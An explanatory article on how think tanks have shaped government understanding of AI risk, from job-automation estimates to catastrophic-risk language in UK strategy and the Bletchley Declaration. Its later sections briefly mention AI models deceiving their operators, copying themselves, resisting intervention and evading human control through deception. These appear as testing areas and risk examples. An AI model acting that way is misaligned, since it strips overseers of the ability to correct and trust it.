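# How policy think tanks have shaped government understanding of AI risk

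## What is a think tank, and how can it influence a government?

A think tank is an organisation that produces research and advice on public policy. The first appeared in the United States between about 1890 and 1920, and think tanks now advise governments in many countries on subjects from tax to defence. Since the 2010s a growing number have worked on artificial intelligence (AI), and they have given governments different accounts of its dangers. Some describe AI mainly as a threat to jobs and wages. Some warn of catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, such as mass-casualty weapons or people losing control of AI systems. Others write about present harms, the damage that AI systems already do through biased decisions, wrongful arrests or surveillance. People who study think tanks disagree about how much this work has changed what governments believe and do.

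Scholars have never agreed on a definition of a think tank, as the political scientist James McGann found when he reviewed past attempts in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (Brookings, 2016). The usual American definition requires independence from governments, universities and parties. That would exclude RAND, a research organisation in California that has been funded largely by government contracts, and the German foundations that belong to political parties. Under a looser definition, which works better for AI, a think tank is a non-profit or university-based body whose main work is producing policy research and advice for governments. An advocacy organisation, by contrast, campaigns for set positions and may lobby for them.

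### Types of think tank

Kent Weaver, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, set out the standard types of think tank in *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989). The types differ in who pays for the research, who chooses the questions and who reads the results.

A "university without students" is a think tank that hires scholars with strong academic credentials to write books and long studies. Foundations, companies and individuals fund it, and the researchers choose many of their own topics. Brookings is the standard example, and its scholars have written a good deal on AI and employment. The difficulty with this model is that scholars like to be thorough, while officials want something short and without caveats.

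A contract research organisation answers questions set by a client, usually a government agency. RAND is the classic example and now has a large body of work on AI and national security. The client receives the reports and may keep them private. Pressure on the research is also more direct here. In 1995 the US Agency for International Development paid for a study of its programmes in South Africa, which concluded that they deferred too often to the ruling party. According to the Brookings chapter, the agency refused to release the study until that conclusion was removed.

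An advocacy think tank starts from a strong policy or ideological position. Its leaders set the agenda, it often hires from government and politics, and it produces short briefs timed for current debates. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning group in Washington, is a fair example in AI policy. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the foundation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration.

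Real organisations mix these models. RAND has broadened its fundraising beyond government contracts, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works heavily on AI, is part of Georgetown University, which has students.

The line between an advocacy tank and a lobby group is harder to draw. It began to blur with the founding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in 1973. According to *Policy Influence* (Rich, 2009), a Senate aide named Paul Weyrich received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute days after the Senate had voted on the programme. The institute had held the analysis back to avoid affecting the vote. It had reason to be cautious because Congress had recently investigated its president's role in a presidential campaign. Annoyed by the delay, Weyrich and a friend helped start Heritage to provide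 research before votes took place.

Many later think tanks copied Heritage. E. J. Fagan, a political scientist and author of *The Thinkers*, a book on partisan think tanks, described an example to Grossmann (2024) in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*. Fagan had worked at a think tank with no party or ideological allegiance, where three people did research, two lobbied on it and two handled publicity, all following one plan. Some AI groups work in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, publishes policy papers, runs public campaigns and lobbies legislators. Whether such a group counts as a think tank depends on which of these activities is its main one, and outsiders often can't tell.

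### Why governments need outside experts

Congress once had its own source of advice on new technology. In the 1960s and early 1970s, members complained that they did not have scientists to advise them, as the executive branch did. One said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". In 1972 they created the Office of Technology Assessment, overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. By the end it had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995).

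Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics said that its reports took too long for the pace of legislation, that some showed bias, and above all that it duplicated work other bodies could do. Fagan thinks the new majority also expected neutral analysts to give unwelcome answers about its plans. In the late 1980s Heritage had published a volume arguing that Congress had grown too powerful and should cut its expert staff. Newt Gingrich, who led the House when the cuts came, wrote the foreword. If Fagan is right, Heritage helped create a shortage of expert analysis that think tanks then filled. *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, which Fagan wrote for LegBranch, shows that witnesses from six party-aligned think tanks became more common at hearings as witnesses from Congress's own analytical offices became rarer.

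Congress is still short of expertise. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that committee staffs were roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that Congress's support agencies had lost 45 percent of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24 percent were very satisfied with their access. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a science and technology team, which now has more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not replace the old office.

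The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, which draws on the views of more than 140 staffers, scientists, lobbyists and others, describes Congress as one of the most advised bodies in the world, with too few people able to absorb the advice. Aides therefore need somebody to tell them which of forty papers matters, and why. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says that staff now come with requests as vague as "my boss wants to do something on AI". Companies' lobbying budgets suggest that they are also willing to answer such requests.

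The European Commission, which drafts EU law, has a large permanent staff but still spends about €1 billion a year on outside consultancy, studies, evaluations and research, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 17/2022* (2022). The Brussels Times' *EU auditors* reports that the value of these contracts rose from €799 million in 2017 to €971 million in 2020. More than half of the money fell under the budget heading for the EU's external action, so the total is a poor guide to how much analysis the Commission buys for laws inside the EU. But it did contract out the study that estimated the costs of its AI Act.

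### Five channels

A think tank can influence a government long before there is a bill, by shaping which problems officials notice and how they understand them. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues come to officials' attention and others do not. A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasises one problem and so favours certain remedies. Under the labour-displacement frame, AI is mainly a threat to jobs and wages, and the natural responses are retraining and income support. If the problem is that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, retraining would not help and testing before release looks sensible. One frame can also absorb another. For example, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) found that American policy discussion of AI gave a lot of attention to ethics, but partly treated it as a matter of innovation and competition with other countries.

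Think tanks rarely set the agenda alone. In Fagan's view, almost everybody in politics is an "agenda taker". An outside event puts a problem in front of lawmakers, and people with ready-made solutions hurry to attach them to that problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a reform of money-laundering rules that a senator and his staff had already been developing, though it had only a modest connection to terrorism. It therefore helps a think tank to have its paper finished before a crisis.

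Think tanks also influence governments by supplying figures. A researcher chooses what to count, picks assumptions and publishes an estimate. A journalist or official then repeats the number, usually without the assumptions, which can matter more than anything else in the study. Fagan found that a Heritage estimate of the cost of climate legislation assumed wind and solar power would have the same price in 2020 as in 2010. The estimate overstated the cost of new wind and solar by a factor of about eight, and its forecast of economic damage followed from that. By contrast, in the cases Fagan checked, the progressive Center on Budget and Policy Priorities never departed from the neutral experts' numbers, though it put its own emphasis on them.

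Think tanks can influence a government more directly by drafting text for it to use, such as a definition, a clause, a whole bill or a plan for passing one. In the late 1980s the Heritage Foundation hired a consultant to design a system that kept private health insurance but covered everybody. The design required people to buy insurance, subsidised those who couldn't afford it and made insurers accept every applicant. A Republican senator put the idea into a bill in the 1990s, Massachusetts adopted a version under Mitt Romney, and Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act used the same framework. When Obama's bill nearly failed in Congress in early 2010, scholars at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wrote a memo setting out a 13-step procedure for passing it with a simple majority. The memo reached the White House, and the Democrats used the procedure.

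Think tanks also supply governments with staff. Before the 1980 presidential election, Heritage wrote a plan covering every federal agency. Ronald Reagan gave it to his department heads and hired many of the people who wrote it. A think tank doesn't need to brief appointees who already share its view of a problem. In AI policy, fellowships similarly place technologists in congressional offices and agencies, though in more junior roles.

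The last channel, convening, is the hardest to see from outside. A think tank invites officials, researchers and company staff to a private dinner or workshop, where they can try out proposals without committing themselves. The organiser chooses the guests and the question they discuss. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that offers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Such meetings may change how an official thinks without leaving a written record, so their effect is hard to measure.

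### Access, uptake and influence

A think tank's results can be ranked, from lowest to highest, as access, uptake and influence. Access means that its people can reach officials, for instance as witnesses at a hearing. Uptake means that its words, figures or proposals appear in an official text. Influence is a change in policy or official belief that would not have happened without the think tank.

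A think tank's access to government is easy to document from witness lists, and the uptake of its ideas by comparing its text with the government's. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the think tank, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can get closer by checking what officials believed before they received the paper, whether others were already proposing the same thing, and how similar cases went without the think tank. Sometimes they can also send material to randomly chosen officials and compare them with officials who didn't receive it.

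The health-care law shows the difference. It clearly used Heritage's framework, and Fagan thinks that the law's history would have gone differently at every stage without think tanks. But other countries already required people to pay for health cover, so another American might well have come up with the mandate anyway. (Heritage opposed the final law, so an organisation can have real influence and still dislike the result.) The case for the 2010 memo's influence is somewhat stronger, because Obama's chief of staff was then arguing for a much smaller bill, though somebody in the Senate might have found the same route without the memo.

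Much of the writing about think tank influence comes from think tanks themselves. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson reports that directors concede to scholars that their impact is nearly impossible to measure, then tell donors that it is enormous, citing media mentions, downloads and testimony. These show what the organisation did, but are poor evidence of what a government decided.

Officials can also cite research to justify a choice they have already made, so a citation shows that they used the research but not that it changed their decision. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited documents that drew on scientific research, they cited think tanks more often than any other kind of source. But congressional committees drew more on left-leaning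 think tanks under Democratic majorities and on right-leaning ones under Republican majorities, which is what one would expect if members often choose a position first and then find experts who support it.

Several groups may also claim credit for the same result. In the health-care case, at least three think tanks can reasonably claim credit for part of the law, and politicians, unions and insurers also contributed. Even the Philanthropy Roundtable's guide for donors, *Investing in Ideas Influencing Policy* (2023), acknowledges in a footnote that coalitions of non-profits often helped bring about the successes it describes. Adding up every group's claims would therefore overstate their total influence.

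### What political scientists have found

General research on think tanks is more cautious about their influence than their own annual reports are. Rich finds that the growth in their number after Heritage made each one try harder to affect policy but also made it harder to succeed. According to Western News, Abelson's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* concludes that think tanks have less influence than their media presence suggests.

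The sociologist Thomas Medvetz thinks that counting policy wins misses think tanks' larger effect. In *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, he argues that think tank experts have to satisfy funders, politicians and journalists all at once, and that rigorous independent work suffers for it. Describing his book *Think Tanks in America*, Medvetz (2012) says think tanks' main effect has been to push the most independent intellectuals to the edge of political debate. This claim is about which questions people ask in Washington, and it is harder to test than a claim about a think tank's effect on a bill.

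*Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks* (Fagan, 2022) makes the strongest case for an effect on Congress. Using testimony, newspaper citations and revenue from 1973 to 2016, it argues that party-aligned think tanks, especially the Heritage Foundation, played an important part in driving the two parties apart. Testimony by these think tanks rose one Congress before polarisation did, and the two trends match closely. Fagan does not conclude from this match that think tanks were the only cause, because donors, interest groups and the changing geography of the parties also contributed.

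Fagan also found that party-aligned think tanks did little work on science and technology, where the parties disagreed less. AI reached Congress partly as a science and technology issue, which probably left more room for specialist groups than tax or health care would have. Schiff, who studied the early years of American AI policy, found that experts drove most of the agenda and the public had little part in it.

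## What did think tanks tell governments about AI and jobs?

The best-known early figure on AI and jobs came from two Oxford University researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, whose September 2013 working paper put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation. Over the next six years think tanks adapted that figure, disputed it or published their own. The main estimates ran from 9 to 54 percent. Even the lowest and highest started from the same judgements about what computers could do, but the researchers differed over what to count.

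### The Oxford estimate

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) used O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 of their 702 occupations, choosing ones they felt sure about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of data, and a 0 if not. They left the other 632 unlabelled.

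An algorithm rated the remaining occupations. The paper predicted that three kinds of work would stay difficult for computers for a decade or two: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and persuading people. It used nine O*NET ratings to measure these, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The algorithm learned how the nine ratings were related to the 70 labels, gave each occupation a score *f*, and converted the score into a probability with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of zero means a 50 percent chance that computers could do the job, and higher scores bring the chance closer to 100 percent.

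The authors also trained the algorithm on half of their labels and tested it on the other half. It matched their judgements well, scoring about 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This showed that the judgements were consistent, but not whether they were correct.

Frey and Osborne then called every occupation above 70 percent high-risk and every one below 30 percent low-risk. Weighted by employment in 2010, 47 percent of jobs fell in the high group, 19 percent in the middle and 33 percent in the low group. Since the data covered about 138 million jobs, the high group held roughly 65 million. It included most transport, office and factory work, and a good deal of sales and service work. Low-paid workers with less education faced the greatest risk. (Mathematicians were among the safest, which reads oddly now.)

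The paper is more careful than its reputation suggests. Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They meant that computers could take over these occupations within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also acknowledged that automating some of a worker's tasks may free up time for other tasks. Other researchers took up the figure well before the journal version (Frey and Osborne, 2016) came out.

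Frey and Osborne's paper also has a link to the worry that AI could threaten human survival. Its acknowledgements thank Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such threats and put the paper on its website.

### Bruegel's 54 percent

Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, produced a European version of the estimate within a year. Bruegel's *The computerisation of European jobs* explains how the researcher, Jeremy Bowles, took the Oxford probability for each occupation, converted the American occupation codes into international ones, and applied the results to the EU's 2012 labour force survey. The main result, published in Bruegel's *Chart of the Week* (2014), was that 54 percent of EU jobs were at risk. National figures ranged from the mid-40s to well over 60 percent and were lower in the wealthier northern countries.

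Bruegel's analysis applied the Oxford work to other countries and added no new evidence about machines. It assumes that a shop assistant in Portugal does the same job as one in Ohio, so its estimates can differ between countries only because of their mix of occupations. Bruegel also used stronger wording. Jobs that were "potentially automatable" in the Oxford paper became jobs "likely to be challenged significantly" in Bruegel's longer post, although that post also warned readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

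Bruegel told governments to change education so that the next generation would learn social and creative skills. That advice follows from the labour-displacement frame and depends heavily on the Oxford view of which skills were safe. Six years later, Bruegel's *Artificial intelligence's great impact on low and middle-skilled jobs* (Brekelmans and Petropoulos, 2020) still urged governments to prepare workers.

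### Why another method gave 9 percent

Three economists linked to ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, produced a much lower figure. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) found that 9 percent of jobs were highly automatable, both across 21 countries and in the United States alone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, commissioned the paper, and people often call the result the OECD's estimate, though the paper warns against reporting it as the organisation's view.

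The economists objected that Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations, while machines take over tasks, and people with the same job title often do quite different tasks. They therefore used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They assigned Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the American respondents and estimated how those probabilities varied with each person's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then used that relationship to predict a separate probability for each worker, in the United States and elsewhere, and kept the same 70 percent threshold for high risk.

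The number of jobs counted as high-risk depends heavily on whether researchers rate whole occupations or each worker's tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation and retail salespeople 92 percent, so they would count all the jobs in a group of 100 clerks and 100 salespeople as high-risk. But only 24 in 100 American clerks and 4 in 100 salespeople have jobs that involve neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. If, for simplicity, only those workers are counted as high-risk, the total falls to 28 out of 200, or 14 percent, even though both counts make the same assumptions about what computers can do.

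The real calculation used many more characteristics, but the effect was similar. The difference was most striking for Germany, where an earlier study that rated occupations had put 59 percent of jobs at risk and the task method gave 12 percent.

The 9 percent figure has weaknesses too. It relies on the Oxford probabilities, so if the Oxford group misjudged what machines can do, it is wrong as well. Predictions from this kind of statistical model also tend to fall closer to the middle than the data behind them, and some jobs may have dropped below the 70 percent threshold for that reason alone. The result also depends on the threshold chosen. According to press text reposted by beSpacific, a later OECD working paper, which also rated tasks, found that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70 percent chance of automation, and another 32 percent had a chance between 50 and 70 percent.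 With a threshold of 50 percent, the total would be 46 percent, almost the Oxford figure.

Arntz and colleagues thought none of these figures should be read as a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. They expected the main problem to be inequality, since workers with few qualifications would bear most of the burden, and they recommended retraining. So the two sides gave governments fairly similar advice, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of five.

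### Brookings and "exposure"

By 2019 Brookings had moved away from estimating the chance that a job would disappear. In *How machines are affecting people and places*, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) classified jobs by the share of their tasks that machines could do. They put 25 percent of US employment in the high-exposure group, 36 percent in the medium and 39 percent in the low, according to IndustryWeek's *The Effect of AI Across the US and How to Adjust*. The Gazette reported that a job counted as highly exposed if machines could do 70 percent of its tasks.

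The 70 percent line therefore appears in all of these studies but does not always mean the same thing.

| Estimate | Place | What has to reach 70 percent | Share of jobs above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | US | Chance that computers could do the whole occupation | 47% |
| Bruegel, 2014 | EU | The same chance, applied to European jobs | 54% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 21 countries | Predicted chance for one worker's own job | 9% |
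| Muro and colleagues, 2019 | US | Share of the job's tasks that machines could do | 25% |

Workers whom the Brookings report classed as highly exposed may well keep their jobs but do them differently. Only half of one percent of the workforce, about 740,000 people, did work that machines could do entirely, which the report called "somewhat reassuring". Press coverage was less calm. *A.I. and Automation Will Hit Low-Skill Jobs and Trump Swing States Hardest* (Sherman, 2019), in Fortune, called AI and automation "a big threat" to 36 million workers. IndustryWeek dated the high exposure to 2030, while The Gazette placed it over the next few decades.

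The report gave broader advice than Bruegel did. It urged governments to embrace growth and technology, promote constant learning, ease workers' moves between jobs, reduce hardship and help the places that automation would hit hardest.

### What officials took up, and who objected

In December 2016 the US White House published a report on AI, automation and the economy, which cited estimates that automation threatened 9 to 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. It also included a calculation by the president's economic advisers, who had combined the Oxford probabilities with wage data. They estimated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The report proposed more training and a stronger safety net for people who lost work.

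This is good evidence that research on jobs reached the White House, but weaker evidence that think tanks brought it there. The 47 percent estimate came from a university, and the 9 percent estimate came from a research institute that arguably counts as a think tank, though an intergovernmental body paid for the work. Officials could have found both estimates without help from anyone in Washington.

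Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, used the Oxford approach in a November 2015 speech to say that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk. In Brussels, the think tanks' concern about jobs is easier to find in policy than their figures are. One of the three aims of the European Commission's April 2018 AI strategy was to prepare for social and economic change, including changes to work. Brussels-based Bruegel had been making that case since 2014, but so had many others, and the resemblance alone can't show whether its 54 percent figure made any difference.

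The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, thought the alarm was misplaced. In 2017 its president, Robert Atkinson, and a colleague, John Wu, used census records from 1850 onward to measure how fast occupations grew and shrank each decade. They found that this churn had fallen to historic lows, well under half its level in the second half of the twentieth century. They argued that if computers were upending the labour market, the change should have been visible in the records, and that governments should worry more about slow productivity growth.

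That is a fair answer to anyone who thought mass displacement had already begun, but it does not settle the Oxford question of what machines might be able to do later. Frey and Osborne had explained that historical data could not help them much, because firms had barely begun to use the technologies they had in mind.

### Were jobs the main concern?

Researchers have counted the concerns about AI raised in policy papers and official documents before the first official warnings of catastrophe. Job loss was one of several and not the largest, although the most famous number was about jobs.

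The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, sorted AI policy papers published in 2019 and 2020 by organisations working in the United States. It gave each paper a main topic and any secondary ones from a list of 17. The most common topics were, in order, innovation and technology, international affairs and security, industry and regulation, and workforce and labour. Ethics, equity and privacy mostly appeared as secondary topics.

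The main text gives the number of organisations as 42, but the appendix gives it as 36 because it leaves out the 6 companies. The rest are 27 think tanks and academic centres and 9 civil society groups, so not all of the organisations are think tanks.

The "workforce and labour" category covered immigration and the supply of talent as well as the future of work, so some of its papers were probably about finding enough engineers. Retraining came under education. China had no category of its own, and papers on competition with it could fall under security, trade or innovation. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether China ranked above jobs, though international affairs and security as a whole did. It also doesn't cover 2013 to 2018, when the Oxford figure was new.

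In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had listed as key to its AI strategy, about 2,300 pages. Schiff looked for three frames: innovation, ethics, and geopolitics, meaning rivalry with other countries. Nearly every document mentioned innovation (59) and ethics (57), while 37 mentioned geopolitics. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in only 4.

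The figure of 4 understates the importance of competition with China, because officials often combined that frame with the other two. One Congressional Research Service paper warned that US rivals might have "fewer moral, legal, or ethical qualms" about military AI, a concern that is both ethical and geopolitical. Security or military problems appeared in 54 documents.

Workforce and education appeared as a problem in 49 documents, but most of that concern was about a shortage of skilled workers, and the usual remedy was more training in science and technology. Very few documents called for changes to the safety net or to taxes, as the White House report of December 2016 did. The most common problem was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits.

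Schiff could not have found that job loss was the dominant frame, because it was not one of the study's three frames. One person did the coding, the documents come almost entirely from the executive branch, and pooling five years hides any change between the Obama and Trump administrations. Still, if fear of mass unemployment had driven federal policy, one would expect more proposals for supporting the unemployed.

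Jobs had a somewhat larger place in Germany's AI debate. Researchers there coded 1,035 statements about AI from two newspapers, debates in the federal parliament and a government consultation. The statements were made between November 2017 and November 2019, a year either side of the national AI strategy. The researchers recorded the policy issue and remedy that each speaker linked to AI, then measured which issues had the most connections. Technology, commerce and education ranked high in all three settings. Labour was in the top five in parliament and the consultation, and just outside it in the newspapers, where civil rights and health ranked higher. Speakers agreed much less about remedies. Members of parliament talked mostly about investment and education, while the newspapers gave more room to regulation and to action by companies and other private bodies.

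## How did catastrophic risk enter government documents?

In September 2021, fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT, the UK government wrote that it took seriously the long-term danger of highly capable AI with the wrong goals. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. A small network of researchers, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge, had been making that case to officials for years and considerably influenced the official wording. It is less clear whether governments would have reached the same view without them.

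### The older fear and the 2018 report

The fear of losing control of machines is older than the think tanks that work on it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) also mentions I. J. Good's 1966 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine could keep improving itself. By the 2010s, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were working on such dangers.

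In February 2018 people from both institutes published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, several universities and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington. The report left most of the older fear aside. It covered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It excluded mass unemployment and races between rival developers, and mentioned human-level AI briefly.

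Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI could reduce the labour an attack requires. An email written to deceive one particular person works better than a mass mailing but takes more work. If AI does the writing, an attacker no longer has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. More people can then carry out attacks, and more people become worth attacking. They applied the same reasoning to drones, surveillance and propaganda, and listed automated hacking among the threats to expect. Their first recommendation was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.

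Security officials already thought in terms of attackers, costs and defences, so they could accept this without having an opinion about superintelligent machines. They had also heard some of it before. Brundage and colleagues noted that a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report had already raised the subject.

### *Future Proof* and the UK's National AI Strategy

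The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took the wider argument to the UK government in June 2021 with *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report on "extreme risks", meaning disasters of global reach, up to and including human extinction. All three writers knew how to write for officials. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had advised the Prime Minister's Office, and the other two had worked in or for government departments. They made recommendations for the following twelve months, costed many of them, and used traffic-light colours to rate how much attention the government was paying to each risk, with AI rated amber. They also said they hoped to shape the government's "upcoming AI strategy".

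The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published that September, referred to "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and non-aligned AGI would pursue goals that people did not intend.

| Subject | *Future Proof*, June 2021 | National AI Strategy, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | "a human-level AI that is not aligned with human objectives and values" is an extreme risk | The government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously |
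| Tracking progress | The government should "establish its own capacity to anticipate and monitor AI progress" (£600,000 a year) | The government needs "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" |
| Experts in government | A scheme to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service (£1.5 million a year) | Officials will evaluate "technical expertise in government" |
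| Computing power | A free pool for safety research and socially useful projects (£35 million a year) | Officials will evaluate "the value of research infrastructure" |
| Nuclear weapons | A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems | No such promise among the ten actions on governing AI |

The rows on experts and computing power are the best evidence of influence. The government put both subjects in a single action on long-term AI safety, where neither obviously belongs, and both had appeared in *Future Proof* three months earlier. Officials probably drew on the report or on people close to it. A second action committed the government to work with security agencies and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

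The same ideas had also reached officials by other routes, so the resemblance does not show that *Future Proof* was decisive. Ord had made a similar case to Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0033)* before the government finished its Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy in March 2021. That review already included unlikely but catastrophic threats, as *Future Proof* noted with approval. The government also credited its AI Council, a group of outside experts, with a key role in the Strategy. Covid-19 had just given every department a reason to think about rare disasters.

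Officials promised to assess and monitor the risks but did not commit to the proposed spending. *UK's new 10 year national AI strategy released today*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort), reports that the government also wrote that its "first focus" was on existing systems. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the latter from the Cambridge centre, still welcomed the passage on long-term challenges and said the government was taking a leadership position. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was also pleased that Penny Mordaunt, a minister, had spoken about understanding "extreme and existential risks". This is the think tank's own account of its cause's progress, but it suggests that the vocabulary had reached ministers well before ChatGPT.

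### The spring and summer of 2023

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the UK government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

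Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that combines research with advocacy, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The three company heads who had met Sunak all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described as the two most cited computer scientists. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories.

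In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the Center said it hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable. The British prime minister's office had already used the words "existential threats" in its statement of 24 May, so the Center's sentence can't explain them, though it may well have made them easier to repeat.

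### Sentinel and the AI Safety Institute

On 13 June the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, published a paper under the names of Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to "test, understand and control AI". The laboratory would study the most advanced models without trying to advance the frontier itself, develop ways to examine them, keep the government's knowledge close to the cutting edge, and fund kinds of AI that are easier to interpret.

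The UK government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Government, 2023) gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and share information with governments, companies and the public. One of its four areas for testing was "loss of control", which covers whether a model can deceive the people running it, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene.

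The two plans differ most on how much power the new body would have. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to grow into the "brain" of a British and then an international regulator, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under their plan, companies might be legally required to hand over their models' code, and large ones might have to become members. Ministers, by contrast, wrote that their institute was "not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and that companies would share information voluntarily. Blair and Hague also used Google DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as the yardstick for Sentinel's budget.

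The order of events further weakens the case for influence. The Taskforce already existed when Blair and Hague wrote, as they acknowledged, and Downing Street had said in May that it would work on AI safety. Ministers presented the new institute as the next step after the Taskforce. They could have arrived at the idea of a testing laboratory on their own, and they left out the parts of Sentinel that were most clearly Blair and Hague's. The proposal may plausibly have helped by showing that senior figures from both main parties supported a state laboratory, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

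Blair and Hague also complained that recent British AI strategies, including the government's, made "little to no mention of AGI". They overlooked the 2021 passages, a fair sign that those passages had made little impression two years later.

### What "frontier" meant at Bletchley

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for the most advanced models. Its first author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun inside the Future of Humanity Institute. Some of his 23 co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" sufficient to severely threaten public safety. Its examples were a model that would let a non-expert make a biological weapon and one that could evade human control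 through deception.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough for the most capable AI models. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, they can't reliably stop people from misusing it after release, and others can copy it quickly once it leaks or its developer publishes it. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were building, and enforcement, possibly through licences. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders test their models, and keep monitoring the models after release.

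The paper admitted that its definition was too imprecise for a law. It suggested that a regulator could begin with models that advance the state of the art, and identify them by the amount of computing used in training. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the EU's rules on "systemic risk" both used a threshold based on training compute.

The UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments attending, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were most concerned about cybersecurity,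 biotechnology and disinformation.

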